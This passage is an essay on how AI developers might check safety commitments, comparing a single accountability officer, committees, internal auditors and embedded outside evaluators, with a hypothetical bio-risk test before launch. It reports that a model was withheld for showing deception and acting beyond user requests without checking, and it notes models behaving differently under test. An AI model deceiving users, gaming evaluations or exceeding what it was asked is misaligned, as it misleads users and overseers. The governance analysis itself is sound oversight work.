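An internal committee can know more than any one officer. One member might understand viruses, another cyberattacks, and a third how models can behave differently during a test. A chief executive would also find it more awkward to dismiss seven people than one. But most members have other jobs, and each can assume that someone else has read the details. If the committee only advises, as at OpenAI, the chief executive can ignore it.

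Internal auditors have more time to check, and they report to the board. According to Schuett, a chief risk officer tells directors how much risk the company is taking, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that assessment. For example, an AI developer's risk officer might report that a new model gives little help with biological weapons, and an auditor might add that nobody tested the model with the search tools customers will have.

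Schuett expects auditors to help an AI developer in three ways:

- They could find weak practices, such as a dangerous ability that nobody tests for, or worrying results that the model's own developers have played down. They could also sit in on meetings and interview staff to see whether the company really follows its safety framework.
- They could give directors a second source of information. Directors work part-time and mostly hear from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.
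- They could receive complaints from employees who are afraid of their managers. Schuett admits that this is not a typical job for auditors.

Schuett's example of a badly informed board is OpenAI's, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett does not claim that auditors would have prevented the crisis.

He also accepts that auditors would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors could have found flaws that delayed it by further weeks or months. He thinks such a delay would be good for society and perhaps for the company. The danger that senior managers will capture the auditors is more worrying. Few people understand both auditing and AI, so he suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

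Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. At an AI developer, auditors can check an accountability officer's work but can't replace the officer, because they would usually find problems only after a release. They might discover that the officer had approved three releases with unfinished tests, but they would not normally attend the meeting two days before a launch and would have no power to stop the launch.

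### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier AI developer give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He compared them with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. These duties are a large part of an accountability officer's job.

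Anthropic started in October with six employees of METR, the research nonprofit. They received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions but can redact confidential information.

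METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of the first results from such evaluators, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought these models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. If an employee had raised the same doubt in private, the public might never have heard about it.

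METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also dated 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

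*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. The article quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges wrote this in September, before the six evaluators started work. METR's willingness to disagree in public makes the charge of closeness less convincing, but the point about authority still holds. A developer can dismiss its evaluators after an unwelcome report, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. METR also published its review almost four months after the date of the models it covered, which is useful to the public but too late to affect a launch.

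Having several evaluators can also leave some commitments unchecked. If one group studies biology and another studies automated research, each may assume that someone else is checking the company's promises about security. Schuett notes that when different groups check a company without coordinating, directors can tire of their reports while gaps remain. Somebody inside the company needs a complete list of its commitments and who is checking each one.

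### What experts thought in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on 50 safety practices, sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. It ran in April and May 2023, before any developer had published a safety framework. Fifty-one experts replied, though not all of them answered every question.

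| Practice | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer | 30 of 38 (79%) | 1 |
| Board risk committee | 30 of 37 (81%) | 2 |
| Dual control, so that nobody can make a critical decision alone | 32 of 38 (84%) | 1 |
| Internal audit | 44 of 51 (86%) | 3 |
| Outside audits of governance | 32 of 37 (86%) | 1 |
| Outside audits of models | 50 of 51 (98%) | 1 |

The chief risk officer received the least support of the six, but four of the eight people who did not agree answered "I don't know". Support for a risk officer and for an outside governance audit also differed by only two people. The researchers chose respondents for their expertise, so they were not a random sample of the field.

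More importantly, respondents didn't have to choose between the practices. On average, 85% agreed with each of the 50, and it is easy to support both an officer and a committee in a survey that doesn't mention the cost. The results suggest that experts in 2023 saw these practices as compatible, but the survey doesn't show which one a company should rely on when an officer and a chief executive disagree.

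### Two decisions to hold back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the model had shown what the company considered a high level of deception. It would also go beyond what users had asked without checking with them first. OpenAI confirmed this only after The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision.

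GPT-6.1 Astra was a valuable product to give up. People expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new models to sell.

Two months later, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco reported. Its chief executive, Amodei, announced the pause in an essay on his own website. He writes that stopping AI development altogether would be infeasible and undesirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to develop AI safely.

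OpenAI's head of safety and Anthropic's chief executive answered publicly for their companies' decisions, but they may not have made them. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate has the final say, so Jain may have persuaded Altman, decided on his behalf, or explained a choice that others had made. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is supposed to approve relevant deployment decisions, but it is unclear whether the officer proposed the pause, agreed to it, or heard about it afterwards.

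We can't tell from either account who first objected, whether anyone argued for going ahead, or who would have to agree before the company could reverse its decision. It is also unclear whether a written commitment required either decision. We would need these facts to compare an officer with a committee or a chief executive.

Both decisions show that companies under heavy commercial pressure can still choose to wait. But companies have much more reason to publicise their caution than to announce that they overruled a safety expert, so judging these arrangements only by announced delays would probably make all of them look better than they are.

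### An inconclusive test, two days before launch

An imaginary developer plans to launch a model at noon on Thursday. It has promised in its safety framework to finish a test of whether the model helps beginners plan work with a dangerous virus. The evaluators recruited 60 volunteers and gave the model to half of them and only a search engine to the rest, but a software fault spoiled most of the sessions.

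By noon on Tuesday, the evaluators have usable results from 24 of the 60 volunteers. Five of the 12 people with the model completed the task, compared with two of the 12 without it. That difference could easily be chance, but the same proportions among all 60 would be much harder to dismiss. Repeating the spoiled sessions would take nine days, and the framework has no rule for unfinished tests.

The table assumes that the officer and the chief executive must both approve a release, that the committee only advises, and that the evaluators have about the same access as METR.

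| Arrangement | Who learns of it | Who can stop the launch | Who can overrule | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single officer | The officer, because staff must report unfinished tests | The officer or the chief executive | The board | A signed decision with reasons |
| Internal committee | The members, once the chair sends them the result | The chief executive | The chief executive can reject the advice, and the board can reverse the decision | Minutes and a recommendation |
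| Chief executive alone | The chief executive, if someone mentions it | The chief executive | The board, if it hears in time | An approval and perhaps a summary |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, if they are following this test | The chief executive | The company can launch despite their objection | A public report, weeks later and partly redacted |

A single officer decides quickly. The officer calls the lead evaluator on Tuesday afternoon, learns that the fault mostly affected the hardest tasks, and rules that the company has not kept its promise. The launch moves back nine days. But if the same officer had also stopped the previous launch and was tired of being unpopular, they might decide that 24 results are enough. Nobody would question it, because everyone would think the officer had dealt with the problem.

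The committee can't meet until Wednesday afternoon. One member, a virologist, notices that both successful volunteers in the search-engine group have biology degrees, so the figures may understate how much the model helped real beginners. An officer without that training would probably have missed this. Four of the seven members want to delay the launch. To reach agreement, the committee recommends launching on time with a stricter filter and finishing the test later. The chief executive accepts and can truthfully claim to have followed expert advice, but no committee member is responsible for checking on Friday that the filter works.

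If the chief executive decides alone, the result may reach them in a summary from the head of product that reads, "One biology test still running, no concerning findings so far." That is arguably true, and the chief executive approves the launch. Someone who had seen the numbers might have paid for extra staff to repeat the sessions over the weekend, cutting the delay to four days. Aviation's rule would help here by letting a safety manager go directly to the chief executive.

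One of the embedded evaluators sees the result on Tuesday and asks whether the company will delay the launch. A manager thanks the evaluator, and the company launches anyway. Six weeks later, the evaluators report that the company launched before finishing a biology test, though the company redacts the numbers. The public might never have learned this under the other arrangements, but people have already been using the model for six weeks.

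### Does the case for one officer hold up?

The argument for a single officer depends on five claims:

- People look after a commitment better when it is clearly one person's job.
- The officer will hear about problems in time.
- The officer will use their power when the company would prefer that they didn't.
- The officer's judgment will be good enough.
- Naming an officer will not make everyone else careless.

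An accountability officer's basic task is to check that the company completes the tests and reports it has promised, often by certain dates. One careful person with a list can do that well. The banking research found no fall in risk when regulators forced banks to appoint chief risk officers, but that result may not apply here because a bank's risk officer has a broader job. They have to restrain thousands of trades, and many of the losses come from bets that looked sensible.

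It is less certain that the officer will hear about problems in time. After an officer has delayed a few launches, colleagues may start settling awkward questions among themselves. A committee that includes the heads of product and security might hear sooner, as might evaluators who can read internal messages. The best remedy is to prevent staff from releasing a model until the officer has recorded that every promised test is complete, so that withholding information from the officer delays the launch.

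The most serious objection is that the company will capture the officer. It can befriend, wear down or replace one person more easily than it can a whole committee. Even without bad faith, an officer who eats lunch with the launch team every day will want to believe that the fault in the virus test was harmless.

The alternatives have the same problem, though. A chief executive usually wants the release already, even without being captured. Committee members may depend on the chief executive for their seats and salaries, and evaluators may worry about losing access. An officer's signed decisions at least leave evidence. If the officer has approved eight unfinished tests in a row, an auditor can spot the pattern, provided the company lets them see the records.

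One officer will also be wrong more often than a good committee on subjects outside their training. The officer can reduce these errors by consulting specialists and attaching any dissent to the decision. Some will remain, so the company needs a way to appeal the officer's decisions.

The chief executive will complain to the board if the officer wrongly stops a launch, but if the officer wrongly approves one, the executives will be happy and the people with a reason to object will be the evaluators who ran the test. Those evaluators should have the right to appeal to independent directors before the launch, because otherwise every appeal would push the company towards releasing more models.

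Giving all these people a veto could stop many safe releases. If five people judged independently and each wrongly objected to 10% of safe releases, the company would stop about 41% of them. Executives would soon look for a way around the rule. A rule with one or two vetoes and a quick appeal would probably last longer.

The derivatives study gives some support to the worry that naming one officer makes everyone else careless. It linked chief risk officers to more trading in the riskiest contracts, though there are other explanations. A committee can have the same effect, since a product manager may relax just as much when seven experts are checking the work. Airlines must define the safety responsibilities of all managers and employees as well as those of the accountable executive, and an AI developer could do the same.

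The claim about using the power is the weakest of the five. Whether the power gets used depends less on having one officer than on who can dismiss that person, who sets their pay, and whether anyone outside the company's management reads their decisions.

### A design that combines them

The virus test could go quite differently if the company used all four. At noon on Tuesday, the lead evaluator sends the result to the officer and the embedded evaluators at the same time. The officer calls two specialists, and one of them notices the biology degrees. The officer puts the launch on hold that evening.

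The chief executive can now pay for extra staff and launch four days late, or ask two independent directors to lift the hold. The directors would have to hear from the lead evaluator before deciding. If they lifted the hold, they would sign the decision, and the company would disclose in its next public report that it had launched with an unfinished test. If the officer had instead approved the launch on 24 results, the lead evaluator or the outsiders could have gone to the same directors. Later in the year, internal auditors would compare a sample of the officer's decisions with the test logs.

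The officer answers for the ruling on the safety commitment, the chief executive for accepting the remaining risk and paying for the work, and the directors for any decision to lift a hold. This division doesn't bring back the problem of many hands, as making everyone jointly responsible for the launch would. After an accident, investigators could start with three signed documents.

This design would cost a large developer little compared with a delayed launch, but a company with 40 employees could not afford all of it. The smaller company could do without a standing committee, because its officer can consult experts, such as a virologist, when needed. It should keep an outside evaluator who can contact the directors, because an officer is most likely to be friends with all their colleagues at a small company.

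The company could still abolish the arrangement after an unwelcome decision. Amodei's November legislative proposals include embedded evaluators, and a law requiring them could stop a developer from removing them when they became inconvenient. That would answer part of Gyges's objection, but the evaluators would still need someone inside the company with the power to stop a launch.
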